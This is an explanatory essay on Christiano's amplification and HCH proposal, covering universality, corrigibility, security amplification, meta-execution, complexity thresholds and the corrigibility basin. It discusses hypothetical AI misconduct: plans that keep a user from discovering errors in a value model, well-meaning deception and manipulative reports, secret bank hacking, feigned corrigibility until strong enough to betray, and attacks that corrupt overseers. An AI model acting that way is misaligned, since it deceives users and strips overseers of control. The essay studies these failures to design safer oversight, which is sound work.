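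Now take two sets of beliefs, 𝔼¹ and 𝔼², where 𝔼¹[X] is the first one's estimate of a quantity X. A third set, 𝔼, belongs to whoever is comparing them. Then 𝔼¹ *dominates* 𝔼², from the point of view of 𝔼, if for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Suppose X is the yearly maintenance bill for a transit system. You learn that 𝔼¹ puts it at about 40 million and 𝔼² at about 60 million. If the equation holds, your own estimate is now about 40 million. The higher figure doesn't raise it at all, because you think 𝔼¹ already accounts for whatever information 𝔼² reflects. A "nice" property is simple to define and open in the product topology. Openness roughly means that whenever the property holds, a finite number of the estimates, each known to finite precision, is enough to show it. The restriction to nice properties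 helps avoid paradoxes when X itself depends on the estimates from 𝔼¹ or 𝔼².

No fixed system can dominate every computation, because some computation will always be more sophisticated than it. Christiano therefore uses a family of systems A[C] that can grow with C, ideally staying only slightly more powerful than C. A[C] *epistemically dominates* C if the beliefs it states in L dominate those that any reasonable method ascribes to C. The family is ascription universal, relative to 𝔼 and L, if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C.

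Christiano gives examples of how HCH might manage this. Suppose C searches for axioms that would have predicted a set of past answers, then uses them to deduce new ones. HCH can work out how probable the past answers would be if the axioms were true, use Bayes' rule to become more confident in the axioms, and follow the same deductions. The task is harder if C makes its predictions by simulating every atom in a room that contains Alice and Bob. An observer might reasonably say that C has detailed beliefs about Alice and Bob, so HCH would have to work out how the atoms correspond to people. Christiano hoped this wouldn't be much harder than finding the simulation in the first place, though he described this part of the discussion as extremely informal.

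P would have to become more demanding at each level of the induction, because an unaided judge can dominate only very simple computations. The claim might be that Aₙ dominates every computation up to some complexity cₙ, which grows with n. The combining condition would then mean that one more round of consultation always adds enough understanding to reach the next level. Nobody has proved this, and it is close to the original question of whether teams of short-lived judges can follow any kind of reasoning.

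The asking condition creates a conflict that Christiano recognised. He expected people to behave badly if they could receive inputs of any complexity, so he wanted to restrict judges to a small range of inputs. But people have some knowledge that they can use only when they see the whole of a large problem. The restriction makes that knowledge unavailable to the system, which must know every fact that 𝔼 knows to be universal. For the same reason, a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from Christiano's point of view unless he thinks Alice knows everything he does.

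One way out is to judge the system from an equally limited point of view, but this means explaining why anyone should trust that view. When a commenter pressed him on this, Christiano imagined being convinced that, if he knew little chemistry, he would expect good results from an AI. The AI might still cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would have foreseen, but he thought that on the whole he should not expect a safety problem. This gives some reason for confidence, but much less than the induction requires. Christiano considered the dependence on a point of view a flaw that a better definition would remove.

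Even a universal system would not meet the reading condition by itself. If it has information showing that a paragraph will corrupt the reader, it may still print it because the user asked for it. Someone in the tree has to ask about the danger and care about the answer, so universality is more useful for supporting good intentions than for replacing them.

### Two innocent questions

Christiano puts most of his hope in *corrigible* intent, which means trying to help the user while keeping the user informed and in control. He expects many copies of himself to treat one another this way, each making an honest effort to help the group and point out its mistakes. But he also gave the best-known counterexample to the claim that this would make the group corrigible.

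Suppose the judge at the root asks, "What does the user want?" and receives V, a description of the user's values. The judge then asks, "What behavior is best according to those values?" and receives a plan. Both questions look sensible, but the plan can be incorrigible even if the judges below answer both as well as they can. The judges answering the second question look for whatever scores highest on V, and they can't tell from the question that V is a guess about the user's values. If V is slightly wrong, the user will want to correct it. The correction would lower the plan's score on V, so the highest-scoring plan may include keeping the user from discovering the error.

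One commenter wondered whether the questions would be acceptable if the second group knew no more about the user than the first, or if it optimised only mildly. Christiano didn't think either change would make the result reliably corrigible. He preferred that the judge ask "what should I do?", given that V is their best guess about the user's values.

The questions differ in how they treat the option of asking the user. Suppose the tree estimates a 70 per cent chance that residents mainly want a fast system and a 30 per cent chance that they mainly want wide coverage. A fast design is worth 10 points if they want speed and nothing if they want coverage, and a wide design is worth the reverse. Asking the residents subtracts one point and always reveals what they want.

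| How the judge uses the guess | Build the fast design now | Ask the residents first |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is speed | 10 | 9 |
| The goal is a fixed blend, 70 per cent speed and 30 per cent coverage | 7 | 6 |
| The goal is whatever the residents want, which is probably speed | 7 | 9 |

In the first two rows, asking the residents wastes a point, because nothing they say could change the goal. The second row matters because of a misunderstanding between Christiano and Wei Dai. Dai had assumed that any sensible description of the user's values would include uncertainty about them, which would seem to solve the problem. Christiano replied that uncertainty isn't enough, and that the system must also represent V as the *user's* values. Otherwise it has no reason to treat what the user says as information about V.

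Dai then asked why the reworded question doesn't just amount to *value learning*, where a system estimates what somebody wants and acts on the estimate while allowing for error. Christiano answered that the judge must also watch for incorrigible steps when working backwards from V. If the reasoning passes through a step such as making sure the user can't interfere, the judge should recognise that step as bad. For the same reason, a judge looking for a way to make the user some toast should ask for the fastest corrigible way rather than just the fastest, or have the judges below work out the advantages and disadvantages at the same time as the method.

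The scheme therefore depends on knowledge that nobody had written down. Christiano admitted that he didn't know exactly what a judge should do to stay corrigible, and he expected progress on the theory to provide much of the answer. Dai noted that he and another close reader had misunderstood the original example, and guessed that most other readers had too. This is discouraging because the scheme's judges would have to interpret similar sentences after only an hour with the problem.

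Dai also had a deeper doubt. When he tried to describe how he helps someone, he found that he forms a picture of the person, uses it to interpret the request, and balances the request against the person's values and their need to stay in control. He thought much of this skill can't be examined by introspection and works only on a whole request in its context. A judge who sees only small fragments, for safety, would lose some of the skill and might become overly literal. The tree could later learn it from people outside, but it would face the same tradeoff, because large questions might corrupt those people and small ones wouldn't draw out what they know. Dai concluded that he could see no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

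### Aligned people in an unaligned group

Dai asked how a judge could count as aligned when the AI trained on that judge did not. Christiano replied that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned", and that nothing automatically preserves alignment under amplification. He added that even one well-meaning person who carries out a long enough calculation by hand can produce a result that works against what they wanted.

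Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who doubted the whole scheme, made a related point with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. Yudkowsky argued that the parts' lack of understanding doesn't show that the whole system lacks it. Similarly, he thought, aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole without further assumptions.

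Christiano suggested two remedies, strengthening the property that the induction preserves and changing the structure of amplification. Mathematicians often use the first. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square. Knowing only that 1 + 3 + 5 is *some* square doesn't show that adding 7 will give another. But if the claim is that the sum is exactly n², then adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives (n + 1)². The stronger claim is easier to prove because each step can assume more about the previous sum.

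A stronger property for judges might require an answer to be corrigible and to list every way its plan would affect the user's ability to intervene. This would rule out the plan that hides V's mistakes, at least if the judges notice that it hides them. The structure might also be changed to forbid any question that asks for the best plan without naming the person it is for. But nobody knows whether a list of such additions would be complete.

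In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky complained that he could see no consistent set of choices under which the whole scheme would work. When Christiano answered one objection, other difficulties seemed to get worse. The four conditions partly support this complaint, because tamer questions protect judges but remove skills they need to combine answers well, while richer questions restore both the skills and the danger.

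Yudkowsky also distrusted recursion as a way to solve a problem that nobody could solve directly. Christiano partly agreed. He wrote that any safe approach to amplification could probably also be used to build a safe but very expensive AI without amplification, and he thought this was a great reason to expect amplification to be hard. The induction can reduce the problem to a single step, but that step still needs a real solution.

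Christiano's other worry was that a large group of judges selects for patterns that spread, as in Wentworth's example of the gripping messages. If each judge passes a way of framing problems to 1.1 other judges on average, one instance becomes about 117 after 50 rounds, whereas with an average of 0.9 it has almost certainly disappeared. Christiano feared that such patterns could become powerful and pursue ends of their own. He thought the problem was probably solvable, but said that the tools to analyse it were missing.

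A commenter in another discussion argued that the most durable patterns would also repair themselves. A small copying error ruins a sequence of flashing lights that brainwashes its viewer, but a moral enthusiasm or a suspicion of outsiders can survive careless copying because each new judge fills in the missing parts from ordinary human nature. Such patterns are a difficult case for the induction, because P applies to one answer at a time and every answer that carries the pattern might have P. Christiano wanted a universal system to understand any beliefs that emerge from this kind of selection, which would at least let some judge describe the pattern when asked.

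### Whether HCH would fail as bureaucracies do

Wentworth's comparison between HCH and a bureaucracy is partly about wasted effort, but it also challenges the combining condition. A commenter called Joe defended HCH, arguing that if the judge is capable and cautious, the comparison shows only that HCH would be inefficient. He suggested that the judge at the root could pass the question unchanged to something like a scientific community, where many teams try different approaches and criticise one another. HCH could spend more than 99 per cent of its time on this kind of checking. Joe saw no strong reason to expect it to give a wrong or misaligned answer rather than admit its limits and offer some helpful suggestions.

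Wentworth replied that some mental work can't be delegated. If you don't know enough about a field to tell an expert from a prestigious fake, you probably can't tell who could judge them either. And if a question fails to express what the person at the top wanted, no one lower down can fix it. Software teams, for example, often build the wrong thing even when their boss has explained the whole problem in reasonable detail.

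The induction addresses the point about experts because, by assumption, every answer a judge receives already has P, so the judge doesn't need to recognise a good one. This assumption doesn't solve the problem of badly expressed questions. It covers only answers to the questions that judges actually ask, and a faithful answer to "What behavior is best according to those values?" answers the wrong question.

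Joe thought a hand-picked team could avoid most such mistakes by checking for ambiguity at every step and using pointers to recover the context. Wentworth objected that if the reply to every problem is that the humans can do something about it, the scheme relies on a long unwritten list of things they must do, and he wanted to see that list in advance. Asking HCH to write it only moves the problem down a level, since those judges would also have to know what to ask. Watching the system wouldn't help much either, because an observer can't notice a missing question without already knowing what it is.

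Joe agreed that there was such a list, and said this was why the system included humans. If anyone could write down all the requirements, there would be little need for a human judge. He was less confident about trained systems, where such elaborate checking would be impractical. Wentworth has the stronger case if the goal is a proof, because "the judges will think of it" only restates the combining condition. Joe may still be right about how well a careful team would do in practice.

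### Deception with good intentions

Judges with good values might also mislead the user on purpose. The philosopher who had excluded outside adversaries argued that if the person HCH imitates wouldn't deliberately manipulate us, HCH won't either. A commenter objected that this is like saying that someone who wouldn't do a thing still wouldn't do it if they had a trillion dollars. At best HCH keeps the person's values, and what someone with those values would do depends on what they know and can do. The commenter expected HCH to lie exactly when the person, given HCH's resources and time to think, would consider lying right.

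His example was a judge who is asked for the capital of France but knows that printing "42" will save the world and printing anything else will doom it. A good person would print "42", and so would a faithful imitation of one.

That lie need not change anyone's values, but a report written from a similar motive could. A judge might believe that the city is about to do serious harm to its bus passengers and that there is no time to persuade the officials honestly, and so write a report designed to frighten them into caring. If the officials would have objected to that method had they understood it, the report has corrupted their values, even though the judge's own values were good. So the property "written by someone with good values" doesn't meet the reading condition. Requiring corrigible intent would rule out the report, but it makes the leaves condition harder to prove, because decent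 people don't always put another person's control above everything else they care about.

The philosopher replied that he wanted only a meek research assistant that would work on whatever it received and help people design something better. The commenter answered that this undermines the reason for trusting HCH, which is that it does what the human would do. A meek system would have to depart from the human in some cases, and somebody would then have to explain why it is still safe in those cases. Checking that outputs stay on the subject wouldn't change the judge's goal, so a judge who couldn't print "42" would look for a permitted way to convey it.

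The motive could also appear suddenly. A judge has little reason to depart from the task during routine research, but it has a strong reason to influence what happens if the next answer would allow someone to complete a very powerful AI. Some supporters want to use HCH for this kind of work, so good behaviour on ordinary questions would be weak evidence about the answers that matter most.

### A basin of attraction

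An exact induction fails if P ever holds only approximately. Christiano has argued that corrigibility might tolerate small errors. A system that only roughly shares its user's preferences still knows that the user would want the approximation to improve, so a corrigible system would help people correct it and would build more corrigible successors. He called this a *basin of attraction*, in which a system that starts close enough to corrigibility moves towards it. Max Harms, whose related proposal is to make corrigibility an AI's only ultimate goal, expects something similar because an almost-corrigible system would not protect itself against modification.

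A simple model shows what this requires. Let dₙ be the distance between the nth system and full corrigibility, and suppose that

dₙ₊₁ = r·dₙ + e,

where r is the share of the old error that survives correction and e is the new error that each round introduces. If r is 0.5 and e is 1, a system that starts at distance 8 moves to 5, then 3.5, then 2.75, and settles near 2. It never becomes perfect, but it stops getting worse. If r is 1.1, the distance goes from 8 to 9.8 and then 11.8, and keeps growing. Even when r is 0.5, a single large new error can carry the system past the edge of the basin, where correction no longer works. Nobody knows the values of r and e, or whether one number can describe the distance at all.

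Christiano used this idea to answer one of Dai's worries. Dai imagined an AI that is told to make some money and secretly hacks into the user's bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the theft because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He thought a competent system could easily avoid this mistake, and that it wasn't severe enough to push the system out of the basin anyway. Value corruption is harder to excuse this way, because an AI that accidentally changes what its user approves of has damaged the person who was supposed to correct it.

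Another commenter suspected that the broad basin contains systems that only *seem* corrigible until they are strong enough to turn on people. Christiano replied that a system waiting to betray its user was never in the basin. He argued that corrigibility in the basin can't disappear gradually, so a failure has to be a distinct event. Developers would still need a way to prevent that event, such as searching for inputs that trigger it or looking inside the model for signs of a plan.

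Jeremy Gillen criticises the whole picture in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He compares AI developers to a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake but has promised a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Tests there soon reveal leaks and poor steering, but once the builder has fixed those, the remaining faults are ones that only a storm would expose. The builder can still succeed by working out how oceans differ from lakes, but Gillen thinks AI researchers understand far too little about their systems to do the equivalent.

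Gillen doubts that a corrigible AI could make up for this. It may sincerely want to report its flaws, but like its developers, it has to guess how it will behave after years of research and self-improvement. Training can also remove the visible sign of a problem and leave the cause in place. He concludes that this path is almost certain to fail, but accepts that listing faults that could survive every test might lead him to overestimate the danger.

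A commenter asked why there couldn't be a middle stage, in which an AI begins to encounter its own flaws and reports them while it still wants to. Gillen answered that most of the cases he could think of are abrupt. For example, he said, people who notice that they don't endorse a habit usually notice all at once. The commenter pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, with particular doubts and a growing suspicion that they are about to change their minds. Gillen agreed that the comparison was decent, with the developers in the role of a pastor who tries to catch the doubts early, and said that this sometimes works. But he thought each stage could also involve a slow build-up that the person doesn't acknowledge, followed by a sudden change.

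His criticism applies most directly to a series of trained systems that learn and redesign themselves. The ideal tree uses the same judge at every level and resets each copy, so it has no successors that could drift. Christiano has said that his approach does not rely on a model staying corrigible when it enters a new situation. He wants the model to behave corrigibly on every input, and one of his main questions is how much larger a model would have to be to do that in addition to its task. The basin matters less if that is possible, but otherwise developers are relying on being able to notice and correct what goes wrong, which a corrupted user would be least able to do.

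## Breaking questions into pieces too simple to corrupt a judge

Christiano plans to make judges behave well on every input by limiting the inputs they can receive. Adding more judges helps when one fails at random, but an argument for sabotage that convinces one copy will probably convince ten. *Security amplification* is his name for the problem of combining many corrigible judges into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. Developers would alternate this step with distillation, and Christiano wants each round to multiply the difficulty of finding an attack, so that after a realistic number of rounds nobody could find one.

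The process must start with a fairly secure judge. He thinks it probably won't work if random questions already make the judge fail often. Even if it works, it removes only the weaknesses the system inherited from the human. Training can introduce others, which he treats as a separate problem.

### The argument from complexity

Suppose developers can measure how complex any question is. The argument then has five steps:

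1. Let kₐ be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single judge.
2. Let k₀ be the complexity of the "foundational" questions, which are too simple to split any further. If k₀ is below kₐ, all of these questions are safe.
3. The group can split every question more complex than k₀ into strictly simpler ones.
4. So even when somebody gives the group a question of complexity kₐ or more, each judge sees only pieces below kₐ, and no piece that simple is an attack.
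5. If judges who behave corrigibly also form a corrigible group, the simplest attack on the group is more complex than kₐ.

This defines the set S in the inductive argument as the questions simpler than kₐ. Step 5 assumes a solution to the problem of aligned people in an unaligned group, which Christiano acknowledged was still open. The other steps depend on what "complex" means.

### Measuring how complex a question is

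Length would be a poor measure, because a long list of bus stops is harmless and a short threat may not be. Christiano instead imagines that somebody asks him to pick a question at random, using any strategy that isn't actively evil. He might type a random string 5 per cent of the time, ask about an event in his own life 2 per cent of the time, and so on. Let µ(Q) be the probability that this process produces the question Q. Its complexity is

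k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits. A question that turns up about once in a thousand draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that turns up about once in a million has 20.

In the most important strategy, which Christiano uses half of the time, he picks a random question, imagines answering it, and picks one of the subquestions that would come up. A subquestion that comes up in answering many different questions is therefore likely to be picked, so it counts as simple.

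Suppose that Q′ is a subquestion of several possible parents Q₁, Q₂, and so on, and that each parent has N subquestions. The process picks the parent Qᵢ with probability µ(Qᵢ) and then chooses Q′ from its N subquestions with probability 1/N. Since it uses this strategy half of the time,

µ(Q′) ≥ [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …] / 2N.

Q′ is simpler than its actual parent Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The inequality guarantees this whenever

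µ(Q) / [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …] < 1/2N.

The left-hand side is the chance that somebody who saw only Q′ would correctly guess that it came from Q. So a subquestion is simpler than its parent if the parent is hard enough to guess from it. If N is 16, the chance of a correct guess must be below 1 in 32. Because 32 is 2⁵, each subquestion must discard about 5 bits of information about its parent.

For example, take a parent with a complexity of 40 bits and 16 subquestions, and suppose that all the possible parents of one subquestion are equally likely:

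| Possible parents | Complexity of the subquestion |
|---|---|
| 10 | at most 41.7 bits |
| 32 | at most 40 bits |
| 100 | at most 38.4 bits |
| 1,000 | at most 35 bits |

In the first row, the subquestion might still be simpler than its parent, but the inequality doesn't prove it. In the transit tree, if [a] is a pointer that the judge need not follow, "How much did [a] cost?" could come from thousands of questions about tunnels, buses or bridges, whereas "How much did it cost to repair the Elm Street tunnel after the flood?" has few possible parents. Similarly, when a question contains a brainwashing text, any subquestion that quotes the text in full reveals its parent, so the judges have to break the text up.

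An attacker won't pick questions at random, so Christiano's definition also measures the complexity of a distribution η, such as the questions an attacker tends to send. This complexity is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) for any question Q, and he describes it as the number of bits of selection pressure needed to get a sample from η. If attacks make up a share p of questions drawn at random from µ, an attacker limited to s bits succeeds with probability at most 2ˢ × p.

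Christiano didn't think this was the right definition and expected that somebody could find a better one. He suspected that a proof would need the network linking subquestions to their parents to be a *small set expander*, in which any small group of questions has many links to questions outside it. Otherwise, some strange questions might lead only to one another and never get simpler.

### What testing could show

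A developer can look for simple attacks by trying many questions on a person. Christiano's test subject is a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher whom the developers have briefed on every problem they can think of. Someone who generates one question every 30 seconds in a 40-hour week produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. He guessed that testers who deliberately searched for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. A year of questions from ten people would then be equivalent to 20 million to 2 billion random questions, so he judged that 100 million, or 10⁸, was well within reach.

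Christiano would have been surprised if such a search had found an attack on a careful judge. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions to contain no attack and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and he didn't know where between them attacks would begin to appear. Saunders treated the two figures as the number of different inputs that a judge is allowed to receive, and worked out roughly what each would permit:

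| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any phrase from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any string of lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| A greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

A judge at the safe end can read about ten words at a time, much less than the ten-page notes that some of Ought's programmers could not cope with.

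Random testing gives a weaker guarantee than the figure of 100 million suggests. If 10⁸ random questions reveal no attack, we can be 95 per cent confident that attacks make up less than about 3 in 100 million of the questions that µ produces. An attacker with 20 bits of selection, roughly the ability to pick the best of a million attempts, might still succeed 3 per cent of the time. Against an attacker with 25 bits, the test provides no guarantee. Checking every permitted input would avoid this problem. At Christiano's rate, checking 10⁸ inputs would take about 500 person-years, which is feasible for a large company, but checking 10³⁰ would be hopeless.

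Subquestions also have to be much simpler than their parents, or the tree becomes enormous. Getting from 10³⁰ down to 10⁸ means losing about 73 bits. At the rates in the earlier table, this takes 15 levels and about 10¹⁸ leaves with 1,000 possible parents, or 45 levels and about 10⁵⁴ leaves with 100. Even with distillation, the model would have to learn to do the work of every level.

### Answering a question that nobody reads

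If reading a question could corrupt a judge, the judge can't safely read it in order to split it. Christiano proposes *meta-execution*, in which judges handle a question without any of them seeing the whole of it. They work with messages, each containing a little text and pointers to other messages or judges. A judge can follow a pointer, start a new judge, send a message to another judge, or reply to whoever asked. Each of the first three actions uses up part of a fixed budget. Nobody can alter a message, so a judge who wants a list sorted has to ask for a new list.

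Even the judge at the top doesn't receive the user's question directly. The starting message is something like "What should an agent in state [1] do after receiving input [2]?", where [2] is a pointer to the user's text. Christiano described the scheme as strong HCH with this extra level of indirection and a style of programming in which nothing changes once created. A commenter, Donovan, asked whether the security comes from the indirection and the capability from the rest. That reading fits Christiano's account of the benefit, in which only the judges who look at small pieces of the input see any of it directly. The others see only what other judges have chosen to write, so an attacker has to get past those judges' caution as well.

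Suppose a resident writes to the transit office, "Close the stop and my mother stays home." The office wants to know whether the resident supports the closure.

1. The first judge sees "Does the writer of [letter] support [closure]?" and asks another judge what [letter] means.
2. That judge sees "What is the meaning of the sentence with the list of words [w]?" and asks for the meaning of each half of the list, without reading either half.
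3. A judge near the bottom sees the single word "stop" and lists its possible meanings, including the act of halting and a place where buses halt.
4. Other judges see questions such as "Is [x] something that a person could [y]?" and discard the combinations that make no sense.
5. The first judge receives the reply "The writer says that [event] will follow from [closure]" and asks whether the writer would welcome [event].
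6. The answer is no, so the first judge replies that the writer opposes the closure.

None of the judges has read all eight words. A judge could safely read a sentence this short, but the method also applies to a thousand-word letter. Early rounds could train a model that handles single sentences securely, and later rounds could use that model on paragraphs. Christiano wanted judges to be more careful with smaller tasks, where care takes less effort.

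The system also produces its answer in pieces. It asks for the first character, then for the rest of the string, and so on, and it can reduce each request to yes-or-no questions. This protects the judges, but it also means the user may be the first person to read the finished text.

### Three kinds of attack

Christiano tried the idea on three imaginary weaknesses. The first is a magic phrase, "not playing solitaire", that makes judges fail as soon as they see or even think of it. Under meta-execution, judges see "the sentence with the list of words [x]" instead of the phrase. They don't know which words are dangerous, but they can choose their own wording partly at random. An attacker then has to create a situation in which cautious judges are likely to produce the phrase themselves, which seems much harder than sending it to them.

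The second is an argument that wrongly convinces people, perhaps of almost anything. This is the closest of the three to value corruption. Breaking up the words doesn't help, because somebody has to assess the argument eventually. Christiano would have judges assess it abstractly by asking "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" and then reviewing the list of steps to see whether the argument should have convinced them. If one step contained a trick, they could split that step further.

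He saw that an argument might pass every such review. It would convince the judge, the record of how it did so would also seem convincing, and so would the record of that review. More rounds of splitting would never expose it. He found it very hard to think of a plausible example, and noted that surviving every review strongly suggests that an argument is "convincing for endorsed reasons". Being convincing for endorsed reasons is close to the test for value corruption, but a list of steps records only what the argument included, so a hundred true and relevant facts about delayed motorists could pass every review even if nobody had asked about the bus passengers.

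The third weakness is a faulty intuition that can't be broken down. For example, a thought experiment about simulations and torture might make a person panic and answer irrationally. Judges could vary the details, ask whether people are reliable on this kind of question, and treat the reaction as one piece of evidence among several. If the intuition survived all this, Christiano wasn't sure what grounds anyone would have for calling it a weakness.

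He presented these as reasons for optimism and didn't claim to have proved anything. In a later note, he wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own.

A system can also be open to attack even if nobody can corrupt any of its judges. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains that a scheme with recursion and pointers can carry out any computation, with each judge performing one step of a simple machine. One respondent to Christiano's request for criticisms argued from this that meta-execution limits the danger to individual judges but leaves the whole system vulnerable. For instance, the input might describe a program that writes propaganda. Each judge could perform one harmless step, such as changing a symbol or moving along a list, and the user would receive the propaganda. Judges could refuse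 to run programs that nobody has explained, but they might need to see more than one step to recognise a disguised program.

### What a translator can't explain

Some skills can't be used fully when a task is split into small pieces. Somebody who has learned French from thousands of examples can translate a sentence but can't explain how. They need to see the whole sentence to use what they know, so a judge who sees one word at a time can't use most of that knowledge. Christiano, who credited this example to Wei Dai, proposed splitting such tasks anyway and accepting worse translations. After enough rounds, the system might lose all ability to translate French and be able only to suggest that the user consult a dictionary. He called this kind of judge an *impoverished overseer*, one who can respond only to the billion or so most common questions.

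Dai's worry about tacit skill in helping people comes from applying the same example to the safety scheme itself. Losing French is a nuisance, but a judge who can no longer tell what a request means may do harm while trying to help. A judge with a shallow grasp of a language often doesn't notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so they don't know to ask. The full sentence in the resident's letter is clearly a warning, but a judge who sees only its first three words might reasonably report that the writer is asking the office to close the stop. If the judges above build on that report, the office will count a complaint as support.

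Dai tested the method on a sentence saying that some of the undisciplined children in a class couldn't sit still for long. The sentence could mean that only some of the undisciplined children fidgeted, or that undisciplined children in the class fidgeted in general. Christiano sketched a procedure that tries every way of dividing the sentence in two, lists the likely meanings of each part, and compares the combinations. He said the procedure would have to go much deeper to find the second reading, and might need to search a very large database of text. He hadn't worked through the full tree because that would take exponentially long by hand. One example is weak evidence, but it shows how much work it can take to replace a person's ordinary reading of a sentence.

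Larger pieces would restore the judge's skill but make the attacks possible again. Saunders described the two extremes as separate schemes. A *high-bandwidth* judge gets between 15 minutes and a day and can read anything that fits in that time. It understands requests as people normally do, but if one copy is corrupted, it could easily corrupt others. A *low-bandwidth* judge receives only inputs from a small fixed set, so they can be tested, but a lookup table could do the same job.

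Saunders warned that people could become overconfident by combining the evidence for the two schemes. The high-bandwidth version is easy to picture and could run today, but Christiano's argument that the method would stay secure as it grew more capable was mostly about the low-bandwidth version. Saunders became more nervous about the approach once he noticed this. In his view, the low-bandwidth system requires people to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI learns from that instead of learning to reason from humans. Christiano also thought it might be possible to keep a high-bandwidth judge and make the trained model secure by other means.

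### A small core of reasoning

Christiano's main reply to Dai is that the judges don't need every human skill, only enough to recover the others. A set of simple questions is a *universal core* if enough judges who can answer only those questions could still produce arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning. If people can do this at all, a core must exist, because it could include every question a person can express in a lifetime. It is hard to find one small enough to test. Christiano estimated that, if amplification works well, there is about a 50 per cent chance that it would use an explicit core that researchers understand, and the same chance that it would use a messy one learned from humans.

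Christiano wanted a core to get better at understanding users and noticing ambiguities as the system grew, without ever working against the user's control. He didn't expect it to be good at either from the start. The system could consult translators, read books and ask people questions, then store what it had learned. He granted that outside sources carry their own risks, and claimed only that this approach might separate those risks from the problem of training the system. He also granted that even with a good core, nobody would know whether values can avoid drifting over long deliberation.

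To argue that very small pieces can be enough, Christiano described a game based on Geoffrey Irving's work on debate. Two players argue about what an image shows, and each has to defend a claim such as "it's a cat" with simpler claims about pointed ears, then about lines and angles. If they still disagree at the end, the judge can look at one pixel. After three games, Christiano believed the honest player could win quite easily. He took this as a strong sign that amplification could classify images too, even though people don't recognise cats this way. But three informal games between people who could see the whole picture don't show that a low-bandwidth judge could have thought of the right subclaims.

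Dai pointed out that learning to do a task through small pieces may also be harder than learning the task directly. Machine learning systems can learn translation from pairs of sentences, but he knew of none that could learn enough linguistics to translate from first principles. Similarly, a model might learn to predict a property of a molecule far more easily than it could learn every step of a quantum mechanical simulation. Christiano agreed that amplification has this limit. He thought the system would sometimes have to use a pattern that works without anyone knowing why, and that developers would then need a separate argument that the pattern was safe. Using such patterns keeps the system competitive, but it allows some of the unexplained reasoning that the small pieces were supposed to exclude.

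Dai asked what the humans were still for if judges couldn't use their natural understanding of people. They would become "human transistors" who carry out mechanical steps, and the developers might as well write the algorithm themselves. Christiano gave two answers. The first, which he considered more important, was that someone may know an algorithm that works but is exponentially slow, and amplification could turn it into something fast enough to compete. The second was that even a human restricted to small inputs can do much more than hand-written code.

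Saunders illustrated the second answer with a world without dictionaries, where asking a person what one word could mean would take much less effort than compiling a dictionary for a program. Dai replied that dictionaries do exist and aren't very expensive to make. He added that the first answer doesn't require a human, only a slow algorithm to start from. Christiano accepted that this was a real possibility, but said he knew of no other way to make such an algorithm competitive.

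When a judge performs only one mechanical step, most of the safety has to come from whoever designed the steps. The usual defence of imitated judges is that they bring a decent person's judgement to every question, and a mechanical step uses very little of it. A lookup table can contain bad answers even though it has no values to corrupt, and the people who wrote it worked on the problem for years without being reset as the judges are.

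### What a proof would need

Dai's objection adds a third threshold to the two in Christiano's argument. Let kᵤ be the smallest limit on complexity at which large groups of judges can still reason about anything they need to. The scheme works only if

kᵤ ≤ k₀ < kₐ.

There has to be a level at which questions are too simple to contain an attack but still rich enough to rebuild everything that matters, including the ability to understand what a user wants. Testing could give some evidence that kₐ, the upper limit for safety, is above a certain level. Nobody has a comparable estimate of kᵤ, the minimum needed for rebuilding, and if it is higher than kₐ, no way of splitting questions would be both safe and sufficient.

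Proving the claim would also require a better measure of complexity and showing that every question above k₀ has subquestions that are simpler by a useful amount. The proof would have to cover answers as well as questions, because a judge reads both, and meet the combining and reading conditions of the inductive argument. Security amplification does little for the reading condition, because it keeps judges from seeing things whole but still shows the reader the whole output at once.

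Christiano thought that experiments with people could settle much of this long before powerful AI existed. Researchers could test whether groups assess arguments at least as well abstractly as they do directly, or whether a group can make good decisions while keeping one chosen idea from reaching its members, even when an attacker tries to introduce it. He spent part of a summer trying meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer. The project left him more optimistic about these claims but unsure whether the method was a practical way to automate programming. Ought later gave judges small pieces in experiments with film reviews, but it measured whether the group reached the right answer, not whether the group was harder to corrupt than one person.

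Christiano called the analysis of complexity an important question and expected to come back to it, but no improved definition seems to have followed. By the time Filan (2021) interviewed him, he had left OpenAI and was working at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has since turned to a different approach. ARC hopes to monitor a model's training and detect structure as the training process adds it, which involves no tree of judges.

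## How errors add up among copies of one judge

The inductive argument needs every answer in the tree to be sound, but no real judge is that reliable. A more realistic assumption is that each answer has some small probability ε of being bad, meaning that it lacks the property P even though every answer the judge relied on had it. An attack, a corrupted judge or an ordinary mistake might cause a bad answer.

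### One tree with 88,573 judges

Suppose each judge splits their question into three, and the splitting continues for ten levels below the root. The tree then has

1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,573 judges,

of whom 59,049 are at the leaves. If ε is 1 in 10,000, we should expect about nine bad answers. The chance of getting none is about 1 in 7,000.

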